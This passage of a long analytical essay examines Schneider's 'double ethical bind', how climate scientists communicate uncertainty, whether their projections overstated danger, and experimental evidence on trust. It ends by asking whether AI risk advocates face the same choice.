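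This test is strict, because a reader who took "very likely" to mean 85–99% would fail it. But many readers were much further off. Of those who saw only the sentences, about a third gave "very likely" a range entirely below 90%, and half gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above 10%. Giving readers the definitions hardly improved the results for either term.

The wording may have caused some of the readers' difficulty. The researchers had rewritten a few sentences to get enough with negative terms, which produced statements such as one that heat waves are "very unlikely" not to become more frequent. However, they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, and readers did just as badly with "very likely", which did not appear in any such double negatives.

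*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) found the same pattern in a much bigger survey, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel meant. Readers will therefore underestimate the danger when scientists call more heat waves "very likely", and overestimate it when scientists call an abrupt change in Atlantic currents "very unlikely", as the 2007 report did. Scientists who follow every rule for calibrated language can still make an unlikely catastrophe sound more probable than they believe it is.

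Printing the numbers next to the words helped in all the samples. People who read "very likely (greater than 90%)" interpreted the term more as intended, told the terms apart better and agreed more with speakers of other languages. Budescu recommended that the panel always print the numbers, and that it let authors give a narrower range when the evidence allowed. Under the current scale, "likely" covers anything above 66%, including 99%.

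Budescu also wanted to redefine the terms to match how people use them. His team derived new boundaries from its American respondents' everyday usage and tested them on the Australian and British answers. About 40% of those answers fitted the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the panel's own. Most still didn't fit, though, and a looser definition of "very likely" would give readers less information. Adding the number seems the better remedy, and it takes about a second to say. According to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, whose author had worked with Budescu's team, the panel amended its guidelines partly in response to the 2009 experiment. In 2016 Budescu was still asking it to print the numbers every time.

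### Whose judgement?

Even readers who understand a probability may ask why they should believe it. Curry credited Schneider with making the panel deal with uncertainty, but she thought his approach ended in elitism, relying too much on expert judgement and on a consensus among a few. She argued that this left climate scientists badly exposed in the Climategate affair of 2009, when somebody published many private emails between researchers. If people accept a number mainly because experts agreed on it, anything that makes the experts look bad will also weaken their trust in the number.

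Russill wrote that Schneider recognised this tendency to privilege experts but accepted it as a necessary consequence of facing the problem, and did not examine it as a value built into his method. Russill also asked whether the choice between kinds of probability favours a policy. Expert judgement is available early, so people who want early action have a reason to give it weight. A demand for objective proof helps those arguing for delay, because nobody can supply such proof in advance.

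Schneider had answered much of this before Curry wrote. When one critic compared the confidence scale to doing "seat-of-the-pants statistics over a good beer", Schneider asked whether he and his colleagues would make less credible estimates than their finance minister or the president of the US Chamber of Commerce. He told Congress that "there are no hard statistics on the future", and that the alternative to judgement was to wait and see what happened, with everyone on Earth living through the experiment.

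This shows that somebody has to judge and that climate scientists are better placed than most, but it doesn't show that they judge well. His own 2006 paper has some of the best evidence for Curry's side. He noted there that people tend to be overconfident, so the true range of outcomes is probably wider than the one experts give. For 25 years, scientists had confidently said that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and he reported that half of the newer estimates fell outside that range. (The old range has since recovered. In 2021 the panel put the likely figure at 2.5 to 4°C.)

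Some decision analysts would rather depend less on agreed probabilities. Lempert and his co-authors (2004) criticised the approach they called "predict-then-act", in which experts first settle the odds of each future and policymakers then pick the policy with the best expected result. The alternative is to look for policies that do tolerably well across many futures. Schneider's comparison with insurance fits this approach, since homeowners buy fire cover without knowing the exact chance of a fire. Someone who would buy it whether the chance was 2% or 10% doesn't need the experts to agree on which is right. But they need to know that the chance isn't one in 100 million, the figure Schneider gave for a giant asteroid hitting the Earth in any one year.

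Curry objected that Schneider and his colleagues appealed to consensus and authority even after he had advised scientists to state how certain they are and how subjective that estimate is. She had no objection to the advice itself. A single figure negotiated by a committee is open to her complaint because it hides how far the members disagreed. Schneider asked the right question in his paper, "What probabilities and from whom?", and mentioned a study that suggests one way to answer it. Granger Morgan and David Keith had asked climate experts for their own estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and the answers covered a wider range than the models did.

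## Did climate scientists in fact overstate the danger?

Schneider's remark can't show whether climate scientists exaggerated, because their forecasts could be right or wrong whether or not they wanted to frighten people. But anyone can check the forecasts themselves, which include dates and numbers. The warming projections that scientists published in journals have mostly held up. Critics have a better case on emissions, because for years many scientists treated an extreme emissions forecast as the normal one.

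### Projections against thermometers

The fullest check of past projections is *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, published online in December 2019. They looked for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both the world's average temperature and the carbon dioxide driving it, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. They added one projection from each of the IPCC's first three assessments, for a total of 17. They then compared the warming in each projection with five temperature records, from the year it was published to 2017 or its last year, whichever came first. The modelers could not have tuned their models to match these temperatures, which had not yet been recorded.

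Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observed warming, allowing for uncertainty. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little. If scientists had been inflating their numbers, more of the misses should have been too high, though there were only seven and three of them came from a single paper.

A projection can miss because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and his co-authors used radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that gases and particles cause, in watts per square metre. They divided the warming (ΔT) by the increase in forcing from human activity (ΔF), and multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

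implied warming for a doubling = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Suppose a model projects 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 watts per square meter of extra forcing, which implies 1.85°C for a doubling of CO2. If the world then warms by 0.4°C from 0.8 watts, that also implies 1.85°C. The model's physics was right, but it overstated the warming by half because the forcing it was given was too high.

On this second test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The table shows some of the results. A skill score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score below 0 means the projection did worse than a forecast of no change.

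| Projection | Years compared | Warming | Warming per unit of forcing | Skill score for warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | Too low | Too low | 0.19 |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | 1981–2017 | Too high | Consistent | 0.76 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 1988–2017 | Too high | Consistent | 0.48 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | Consistent | Consistent | 0.63 |
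| IPCC, 2001 | 2001–2017 | Consistent | Consistent | 0.81 |

The best-known overestimate came from James Hansen of NASA, whose projections featured in testimony to Congress in 1988. His middle scenario, which he thought perhaps the most plausible, overshot the later warming by about 54%. Much of the excess came from overestimating methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Forcing rose 27% faster in the scenario than in reality. The model therefore warmed roughly a fifth too much per unit of forcing (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty.

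Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's four authors, summarised it on the blog RealClimate in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (Gavin 2019). Roger Pielke Jr. commented underneath that the study confirmed what had long been obvious, that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He was right about the forecasts as people heard them in 1988, since nobody at the hearing could correct for emissions that hadn't happened yet. But he also reposted his 2008 comment that there was no point in faulting Hansen for failing to predict energy use or policy. Correcting for emissions makes the test fairer to the models, though the uncorrected comparison is closer to what a listener would want to know.

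Schmidt and his colleagues were evaluating their own field's work, but they published their data and code. They also reported that some of the 1970s models succeeded partly by luck. Those models ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made them too sensitive, and left out every gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The two errors offset each other. The study covers only average temperature, so it can't show whether scientists were right about the harm that a given amount of warming would do.

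### The 1971 cooling paper

The paper with the lowest skill score for warming is one Schneider wrote with S. Ichtiaque Rasool at the start of his career. In *Science* in 1971, they compared the warming effect of carbon dioxide with the cooling effect of aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air. They calculated that if pollution made the haze four times as thick, the world might cool by as much as 3.5°C, and they believed a few years of such cold could trigger an ice age. The *New York Times* covered the story.

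Schneider soon found two large mistakes in his work. He had assumed that particle measurements taken near sources of pollution applied to the whole world, and he had underestimated the effect of carbon dioxide by about a factor of three. Gavin Schmidt attributes the second mistake mainly to the model's treatment of the upper atmosphere and to sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider published a retraction in 1974, discussed the carbon dioxide error in a paper the next year, and redid the calculation with Starley Thompson in 1981.

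The paper was a frightening warning that turned out to be wrong, so critics can fairly count it as an overstatement. But it is poor evidence of deliberate alarmism, because Schneider withdrew it within three years. It also understated the danger he spent the rest of his life warning about.

### Did they understate it?

*Climate change prediction*, a 2013 paper by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, argued that climate scientists tend towards caution, erring "on the side of least drama", because they value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. The paper drew on earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001, for example, the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than in any of the models behind the panel's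 2007 assessment.

To explain the pattern, the researchers interviewed scientists who worked on the ozone layer and on the West Antarctic ice sheet. In February 1992, NASA scientists had warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said in an interview that scientists' own best guesses about the climate were often more pessimistic than the IPCC's reports.

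The ice-sheet case concerns the omission that Keohane and colleagues criticised. In 2007 the IPCC could have presented its sea-level figures as a probable minimum, but it assumed that the flow of the ice sheets would hardly change and gave a range of 0.18–0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several of the scientists who wrote the report told the interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible at the time.

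Brysse and colleagues also quoted Schneider's remark in full. They wrote that, whatever he meant by it, climate scientists as a community had not exaggerated in their peer-reviewed work. They suggested that seeing how critics treated him may have made other scientists more cautious, but they didn't think American politics could explain a pattern they saw internationally.

Schmidt called the evidence "weak tea" in *The best case for worst case scenarios* (Gavin, 2019). He thought that cases like the ice sheets showed a preference for things scientists can calculate, which may produce low estimates even if no one fears drama. He also named researchers who had forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extrapolating a curve, and others who had forecast global cooling in 2008. Stefan Rahmstorf, whose sea-level comparison the 2013 paper had used, replied in the comments that such people were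 exceptions. He argued that scientists are penalised for taking bold positions, and that consensus reports tend towards what everyone involved can accept.

Schmidt is more convincing about motive, because it is hard to tell fear of drama apart from dislike of guesswork from a few interviews. The motive made little difference to readers of the 2007 assessment, who got the same figures either way. But the evidence for understatement is mostly about ice and sea level. Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic error in either direction for temperature.

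### The worst case that became "business as usual"

Climate modellers also need assumptions about future emissions, and here many scientists did overstate the danger. In 2011 researchers published RCP8.5, a scenario in which emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5*, a May 2026 essay by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, says the scenario's designers meant it as a worst case. It was at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. But many people presented it as "business as usual", the most likely result of doing nothing. The essay blames this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

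RCP8.5 leads to about 4.9°C of warming by 2100, whereas the average scenario without climate policy leads to about 3.5°C. A scientist who used RCP8.5 as the expected future could have overstated the expected warming by more than a degree even with perfect physics.

Other researchers pointed this out in journals. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely one. In April 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, by Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, set out new scenarios for the next IPCC assessment. They wrote that the emission levels of RCP8.5's successor "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends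 in emissions.

The old scenario was a set of assumptions about emissions, so dropping it didn't mean that the models had miscalculated the warming those emissions would cause. But Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* reports that President Trump greeted the news with "GOOD RIDDANCE" and said the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong.

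The finished scenarios came out in September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), the highest scenario reaches 3.3°C in 2100, and the one that continues current policies reaches 2.9°C. Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between the old worst case and current policies to progress on emissions, and the rest to the old scenario never having been particularly likely. The split can only be rough, since it depends on what would have happened without that progress. Severe warming is still possible, because the current-policy scenario has a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150.

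Schneider complained in 2001 that the IPCC would not say how likely its scenarios were. If RCP8.5 had come with even a rough probability, scientists would have been less likely to mistake it for the normal case. Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, because they think the necessary judgements are too subjective for researchers to agree on. They do say they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between.

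### An admitted omission

In August 2023 the climate scientist Patrick Brown and several co-authors published a paper in *Nature* about the effect of warming on the growth of wildfires in California. A week later, Brown wrote in the online magazine *The Free Press* that he had left out other important influences, such as forest management and fires that people start, though he did not say the paper's calculations were wrong. He said he had shaped the study to suit leading journals, which he believed preferred papers focused on climate change.

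Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, replied that the reviewers had raised the missing factors and that the authors had argued against including them. That weakens Brown's case against the journal, although he could answer that he designed the study long before any reviewer saw it.

Like Schneider's remark, Brown's essay is about motive, but it also identifies a specific omission in one paper. Scientists often study one cause at a time, which misleads readers only if they conclude that the other causes hardly matter. Brown's account shows how a journal article can overstate the importance of climate change even when all its numbers are correct. A single case can't show how often this happens, and the motive he described was getting published, not winning public support for climate policy.

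### Warnings outside the journals

Journalists have sometimes gone well beyond the science. In July 2017 *New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", in which David Wallace-Wells described how climate change could make parts of the planet close to uninhabitable by the end of the century. The climatologist Michael Mann, whom Bailey describes as not given to understatement, said the article made extraordinary claims without the evidence to support them. One of his objections was to its account of methane trapped in frozen Arctic ground. The glaciologist Eric Steig wrote that the article went "beyond worst possible case" and was the sort of alarmism that scientists "get accused of".

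These scientists corrected a popular story on their own side for exaggerating the danger, which is hard to reconcile with a profession-wide plan to frighten people. Some of them may also have had a tactical reason, because they feared that readers who thought the world was doomed would give up. Gavin Schmidt uses the term "reverse double ethical bind" for scientists playing down the danger to keep people hopeful, but he saw little evidence that they were doing so.

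Schneider's friend and colleague Paul Ehrlich was both a biologist and a campaigner. In his 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb*, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines on that scale did not happen. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), written by a friend after Ehrlich's death, recounts how Ehrlich and two colleagues bet Julian Simon $1,000 in 1980 that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. After inflation, all five became cheaper, and Ehrlich's side paid.

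In 1995, the year before Simon misquoted Schneider in print, Ehrlich and Schneider offered him a different bet. They listed 15 trends that they expected between 1994 and 2004, including more carbon dioxide, higher temperatures, less fertile cropland per person and a wider gap between rich and poor. Simon refused. He wanted to bet on human welfare itself. In a reply quoted in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, he said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and his opponents would bet only on the weather or the state of the track.

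Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won by gathering data on each trend, using substitutes where nobody had measured exactly what the offer described. After ten years, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won on 11 trends and Simon on one, with three too uncertain to call. When the researchers extended the comparison to recent years, Ehrlich and Schneider led by nine to three, again with three undecided. AIDS deaths, for instance, had risen as predicted but later fell sharply.

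Simon would have won on nearly all of his own measures, with skin cancer an exception. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018, and people had more food. Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events largely vindicated his optimism. Ehrlich's friend at Legal Planet concludes the opposite, because clean air and a stable climate matter to people even though markets put no price on them.

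Simon never accepted the bet, so nobody won. The 11 to one score makes Ehrlich and Schneider's case look stronger than it was, because some of the trends were almost certain and others weren't clearly bad. Less firewood per person, for example, could mean that people had found better fuel. The list suggests that Schneider made fairly modest claims when he had money at stake. But the bet was on the direction of trends, so it would not have tested how much harm they would do.

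### The Energy Department's report

In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a case against climate alarm, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Four scientists and an economist wrote the 151-page report, according to FOX 29's *Dozens of scientists cite errors in Energy Department climate change report* (2025). Judith Curry was one of the scientists. They disputed the link between warming and worse extreme weather, and argued that more carbon dioxide helps crops to grow. Axios' *Mockery of science* (2025) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency was using the report to support the planned repeal of its "endangerment finding", the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases.

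More than 85 scientists replied in September with a critique of over 450 pages. Andrew Dessler, who organised it with Robert Kopp, told Bloomberg Government (*Scientists Assail Energy Department Climate Report as Flawed*, 2025) that the report was full of omissions, simple errors and "cherry-picking citations". *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) compares the DOE report's approach to the tobacco industry's efforts to create artificial doubt. The reviewers say the evidence that climate change threatens health and welfare has grown stronger since the EPA made its finding in 2009.

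The reviewers gave the department detailed objections that it could have answered, although they had organised themselves instead of working through an official panel, and their number doesn't settle who was right. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had coordinated the report. In an interview published on 2 September, he told WYSU (2025), a public radio station, that the authors would correct any errors. The department disbanded the authors' group the next day. Schmidt describes this in *DOE CWG Report “Moot”?* (Gavin, 2025) as an attempt to end a lawsuit over the report, and he expected that nobody would now respond properly to the comments.

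## Does admitting doubt cost a speaker trust or influence?

Schneider assumed that admitting doubt makes a scientist less effective. He thought editors might refuse airtime to a scientist who hedged, and people who heard the hedges might not care enough to act. If he was wrong, much of the double ethical bind disappears, because scientists could state their doubts without losing coverage or influence. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on how audiences react to stated doubt. On the whole, they have found that it reduces trust in the speaker little or not at all, although the wording matters. They know much less about how it affects media coverage and public action.

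### Ranges and vague doubts

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the text.

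The researchers measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Psychologists call a *d* of 0.2 small. It means that about 58% of the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The table combines results from the four online experiments.

| Outcome | Effect of adding a range | Effect of adding a vague sentence |
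|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

People who saw a range trusted the source as much as people who saw no stated uncertainty. Saying only that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust more. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since readers have learned that it may be wrong. They could work out from the range that it was wrong by 5% at most, whereas the vague wording gave no limit. But they did not pay close attention to the size of the possible error. In the second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", without significantly changing how uncertain people thought the number was.

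Some hedges are too weak to notice. In the third experiment, people who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" saw the figure as no more uncertain than did people who read just "116,000". A scientist who adds "estimated" keeps the audience's trust only because they don't notice the doubt.

The BBC experiment used a real story, published on 15 October 2019, about unemployment rising to 3.9%. One version added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The 1,531 readers who answered the survey noticed the extra uncertainty (*d* = 0.19), but it did not affect their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. They already thought well of the statisticians, so the result may not hold for a speaker whom the audience distrusts. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same with COVID-19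 statistics and 10,519 people. A range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

### Forecasts of the sea

All those figures described the present or the recent past, but Schneider was talking about the future. In 2019 Lauren Howe and four colleagues published an experiment in which a representative sample of 1,174 Americans read predictions of how much global warming would raise sea levels. One group read only the most likely figure, another also read a worst case, and a third read both a best and a worst case. The people who read both cases trusted the scientists more, and accepted more of the message, than those who read the single figure. The gains were modest (4.9 percentage points on one measure) but held regardless of education or political party. Adding only the worst case brought no such gain.

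Half of the participants also read a second statement, which Stanford News (2019) quotes: "Storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways." People who read both the range and this statement did not trust the scientists significantly more than people who had read one number and no doubts. The second statement thus cancelled the trust gained by giving the range, but left trust about where it was among people who had read no doubts.

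*Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, from Springer Nature Communities, suggests that scientists weigh the pros and cons of disclosing different kinds of uncertainty. That is sensible advice about wording, but using it to decide what to disclose would bring the bind back. A scientist could leave out the storm surge because it is unpopular, even though it may be what floods the town. That would leave the same kind of gap as the ice loss missing from the IPCC's 2007 projections.

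### When experts disagree

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and sorted them by the kind of doubt participants read about: disagreement among experts, numerical ranges and probabilities, known gaps in the research, or the general point that any scientific finding may change. Ranges and probabilities never had a negative effect overall. Known gaps had mixed effects, and researchers had seldom tested the general point. Disagreement never had a positive effect and had a negative one in 17 of the 48 publications.

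That count makes disagreement look more harmful than it is. In five of the 17 publications, the only negative effect Gustafson and Rice list in their table is that people thought the experts were less certain, which is what people should think after reading that experts disagree. Many of the samples were small, and the review counts significant results without averaging effect sizes.

Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, averaged results across 71 studies with 62,895 participants. Reports of disagreement made people slightly less favourable to the message's subject (*d* = −0.12) but did not significantly lower the communicator's credibility. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility a little (*d* = 0.09). Ranges and probabilities made attitudes slightly less favourable (*d* = −0.15). This last result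 goes against Gustafson and Rice's finding, but it is based on only three studies.

Open contradiction seems to damage credibility more than ambiguity does. In one experiment in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, people who read about the effectiveness of a medicine gave sources an average credibility score of 49 when the information was ambiguous and 38 when it conflicted (*d* = 0.50). Telling them that the sources were doctors raised both scores but left the gap almost as wide. Scientists can't prevent contradiction by wording their own doubts carefully, because a producer can still book someone who disagrees with them.

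The most recent summary, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), covers only trust in the source. It combined 28 studies and found no overall effect in either direction. Stating doubt made no detectable difference in 23 of them. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), 18 of the experiments had words such as "about" or "maybe" in the version that was supposed to contain no doubts. This flaw could hide a real effect, but the result was the same when Dries and colleagues kept only the seven studies without major flaws.

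An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier work, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. People's existing beliefs may explain part of the split. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that stating the uncertainty of evidence lowered trust in it and its source when the evidence fitted people's beliefs, and raised trust when it went against them. Two sets of climate experiments in Gustafson and Rice's table found similar differences. In one, numerical uncertainty raised trust only among people who doubted climate change, and in the other it worked better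 on Republicans than on Democrats. If so, a climate scientist who leaves out the odds gains trust among supporters but loses it among some of the people she most needs to convince. However, Van der Bles and colleagues found no such split over immigration figures, so the pattern may not be general.

### Sharing a message and acting on it

A speaker can keep the audience's trust and still have no influence. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score the uncertainty of over two million tweets about research findings, posted between 2017 and 2023, and found that other users shared the more uncertain tweets less often. Confident tweets may spread for other reasons. One of the least hedged examples in the paper calls a finding a blow to "extremists", which probably helped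 it spread. So the researchers also ran an experiment in which people read more and less certain messages written by a language model and said whether they would share them. People were less willing to share the uncertain messages.

This is the best evidence for Schneider's belief that expressing doubt reduces coverage, though sharing something online is a different decision from booking a guest. Journalists also don't always remove caveats. Gustafson and Rice cite a 2016 study by Sumner and colleagues, which found that press releases with more caveats led to news stories with more caveats.

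Doubts can also make people less willing to act. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports trials in Norway and the United States in which people read about wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. Those who learned how uncertain the evidence was, or saw its margin of error, were less likely to say they would wear them. The researchers call this logical, because people have less reason to do something if it may not work. Guo and colleagues found no significant effect on people's intentions across the studies they combined, so the drop in willingness may be limited to cases like this one, where the doubt is about whether the recommended action helps at all. Schneider's doubts were mostly about how bad the warming would be, and that kind of uncertainty can be a reason to take precautions.

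If people become less willing to act after hearing an accurate account of weak evidence, they have understood the account. A scientist who counts this as a failure is trying to get more action than the evidence supports.

### Does taking sides cost credibility?

Schneider also thought scientists should declare their values and argue for them. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested how such advocacy affects a scientist's credibility. According to The Conversation, in the summer of 2014 they showed American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. Eos reports that the posts represented six levels of advocacy. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* puts the sample at 1,235 and reports that Wilson's credibility did not suffer when he discussed policy options, urged people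 to act or made one specific recommendation. His credibility fell only when he took a position on building new nuclear power stations.

The exception suggests that people object to particular causes more than to advocacy. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) followed this up in *Controversy matters* by varying how controversial the topic and the proposed solution were. As the title indicates, controversy affected how credible the scientist seemed. The Dr Wilson results therefore offer only limited reassurance to a campaigner who moves from a modest request to a drastic one.

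*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, published in 2025, reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. In most countries, most people agreed in principle that scientists should engage more in society and policymaking, but the survey didn't ask them to judge a scientist campaigning against something they wanted.

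The same survey gives scientists a reason to risk admitting doubt. About 78% of people thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57% thought most scientists were honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. In an early experiment on chemical hazards that Gustafson and Rice include, giving a range made people trust the source more but rate its expertise lower. Scientists may benefit from giving up some perceived expertise for more trust, since few people question their competence.

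### The cost of being caught out

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a confident claim turns out to be wrong. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. For half, the official confirmed that it was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. For the rest, he said it was between 50% and 70% effective, explained that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and said it would "hopefully" drive infections down. Everyone then read that, according to the best research, the true figure was nearer 40%.

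Both groups trusted the official equally at first, so sounding confident gained him nothing. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell more among those who had heard the confident version (*d* = 0.34), as did willingness to have the vaccine (also 0.34). The cautious version did less damage even though it was also wrong, with 40% falling outside the official's range. The two announcements differed in several ways, so it is unclear whether the range, the explanation or the word "hopefully" protected him.

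These figures allow a rough calculation of when false confidence increases trust on average. Suppose a confident speaker gains *g* in trust, relative to a cautious one, if nothing contradicts the claim, and loses 0.34 if something does. If the probability of contradiction is *p*, confidence increases trust on average only when (1 − *p*) × *g* is greater than *p* × 0.34, which means that *p* must be below *g* / (*g* + 0.34). In Batteux's experiment *g* was about zero, so confidence never produced an average gain. In van der Bles's pooled figures, dropping a range gains 0.03, so the chance of contradiction must be under about 8%. Dropping a vague hedge gains 0.21, which raises the limit to about 38%. The two experiments differed in speakers and subjects, so these thresholds are only illustrative. But a scientist who says "it will be severe" about a one-in-ten danger has a 90% chance of being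 wrong, far above either threshold.

Other experiments mostly agree. In Dries, McDowell and colleagues' *When evidence changes*, 800 people read a health authority's statement that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. Stating the uncertainty protected the authority against a loss of trust when the evidence changed. Batteux and colleagues also describe three earlier studies of forecasts that went wrong:

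- After a terrorist attack, people found intelligence forecasters more credible, and blamed them less, if they had communicated uncertainty.
- Investors had less trust in financial forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty, though they did not withdraw their money.
- In a study of geological forecasts, researchers found no evidence that certain and uncertain forecasters lost different amounts of credibility after an unlikely event.

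Evidence from real events is much weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that statements from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of that group, or roughly one in five of the whole sample, felt that key information had been missing. These respondents were explaining their own distrust after the event, and might have been just as hesitant if they had received every caveat.

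Researchers disagree about what the pandemic showed. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that some experts think officials overstated their confidence and that trust fell when the evidence changed. Guo and colleagues cite a drop in trust in scientists from 39% to 23%, and link it to the uncertainties scientists faced while they were learning about the virus. That drop alone can't show whether people lost trust because officials admitted too little doubt or because of the doubt itself.

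There is even less evidence on deliberate exaggeration. Batteux's participants learned that an official had been wrong, but were not told that he had known better. Learning that a speaker hid something on purpose would presumably damage trust more than learning of an honest mistake, as Sandman argued about the polio vaccine, but these experiments did not test that.

### One message on one day

Nearly all of the 28 experiments that Dries and colleagues combined in 2026 measured trust immediately after people read a text, and 27 used invented texts, according to Reporterzy.info. An effect too small to detect after one message could add up over the hundreds a scientist may deliver in a forty-year career, or people could get used to a cautious speaker and stop noticing the caveats. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review that discusses Batteux's work, calls for studies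 of long-term effects because stating doubts may make no difference to trust at first but reduce the loss of trust when later evidence is worse.

In Batteux's story the contradiction came a week later, and participants read it within minutes. A forecast for 2100 may not be proved wrong until everyone who made it is dead. Overconfidence about the distant future is therefore less risky for the speaker than these experiments suggest. The risk they suggest is about right for overconfidence about next summer, which worried Schneider in 1988.

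The participants also had no choice about whom to listen to, and no editor had replaced the cautious speaker with a bolder one. If caveats reduce a speaker's influence by leading audiences or editors to choose someone else, researchers who measure trust among people already reading the message will miss the effect.

The experiments also don't test what happens when hostile readers cut out a caveat, which then can't protect the speaker however well it was worded. Participants read the caveat next to the claim, as the researchers had written it, but most people who have come across Schneider's remark since 1989 have read it without his hope of "being both" effective and honest.

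## Do AI risk advocates face the same choice?

AI risk advocates also have to decide how much of their fear and doubt to express in a short message. Schneider assumed that a frightening message would get media coverage that a careful one would not. Many AI risk advocates are instead tempted to sound less worried than they are, because they privately think AI may kill everyone but suspect that officials would stop listening if they said so.

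Campaigners have compared AI risk with climate change before. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent a career on climate change, offers AI campaigners five lessons, and Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* finds an "uncanny resemblance" between the two debates. Neither mentions Schneider, so applying his double ethical bind to AI goes beyond their arguments, and it works only to the extent that the two situations are alike.

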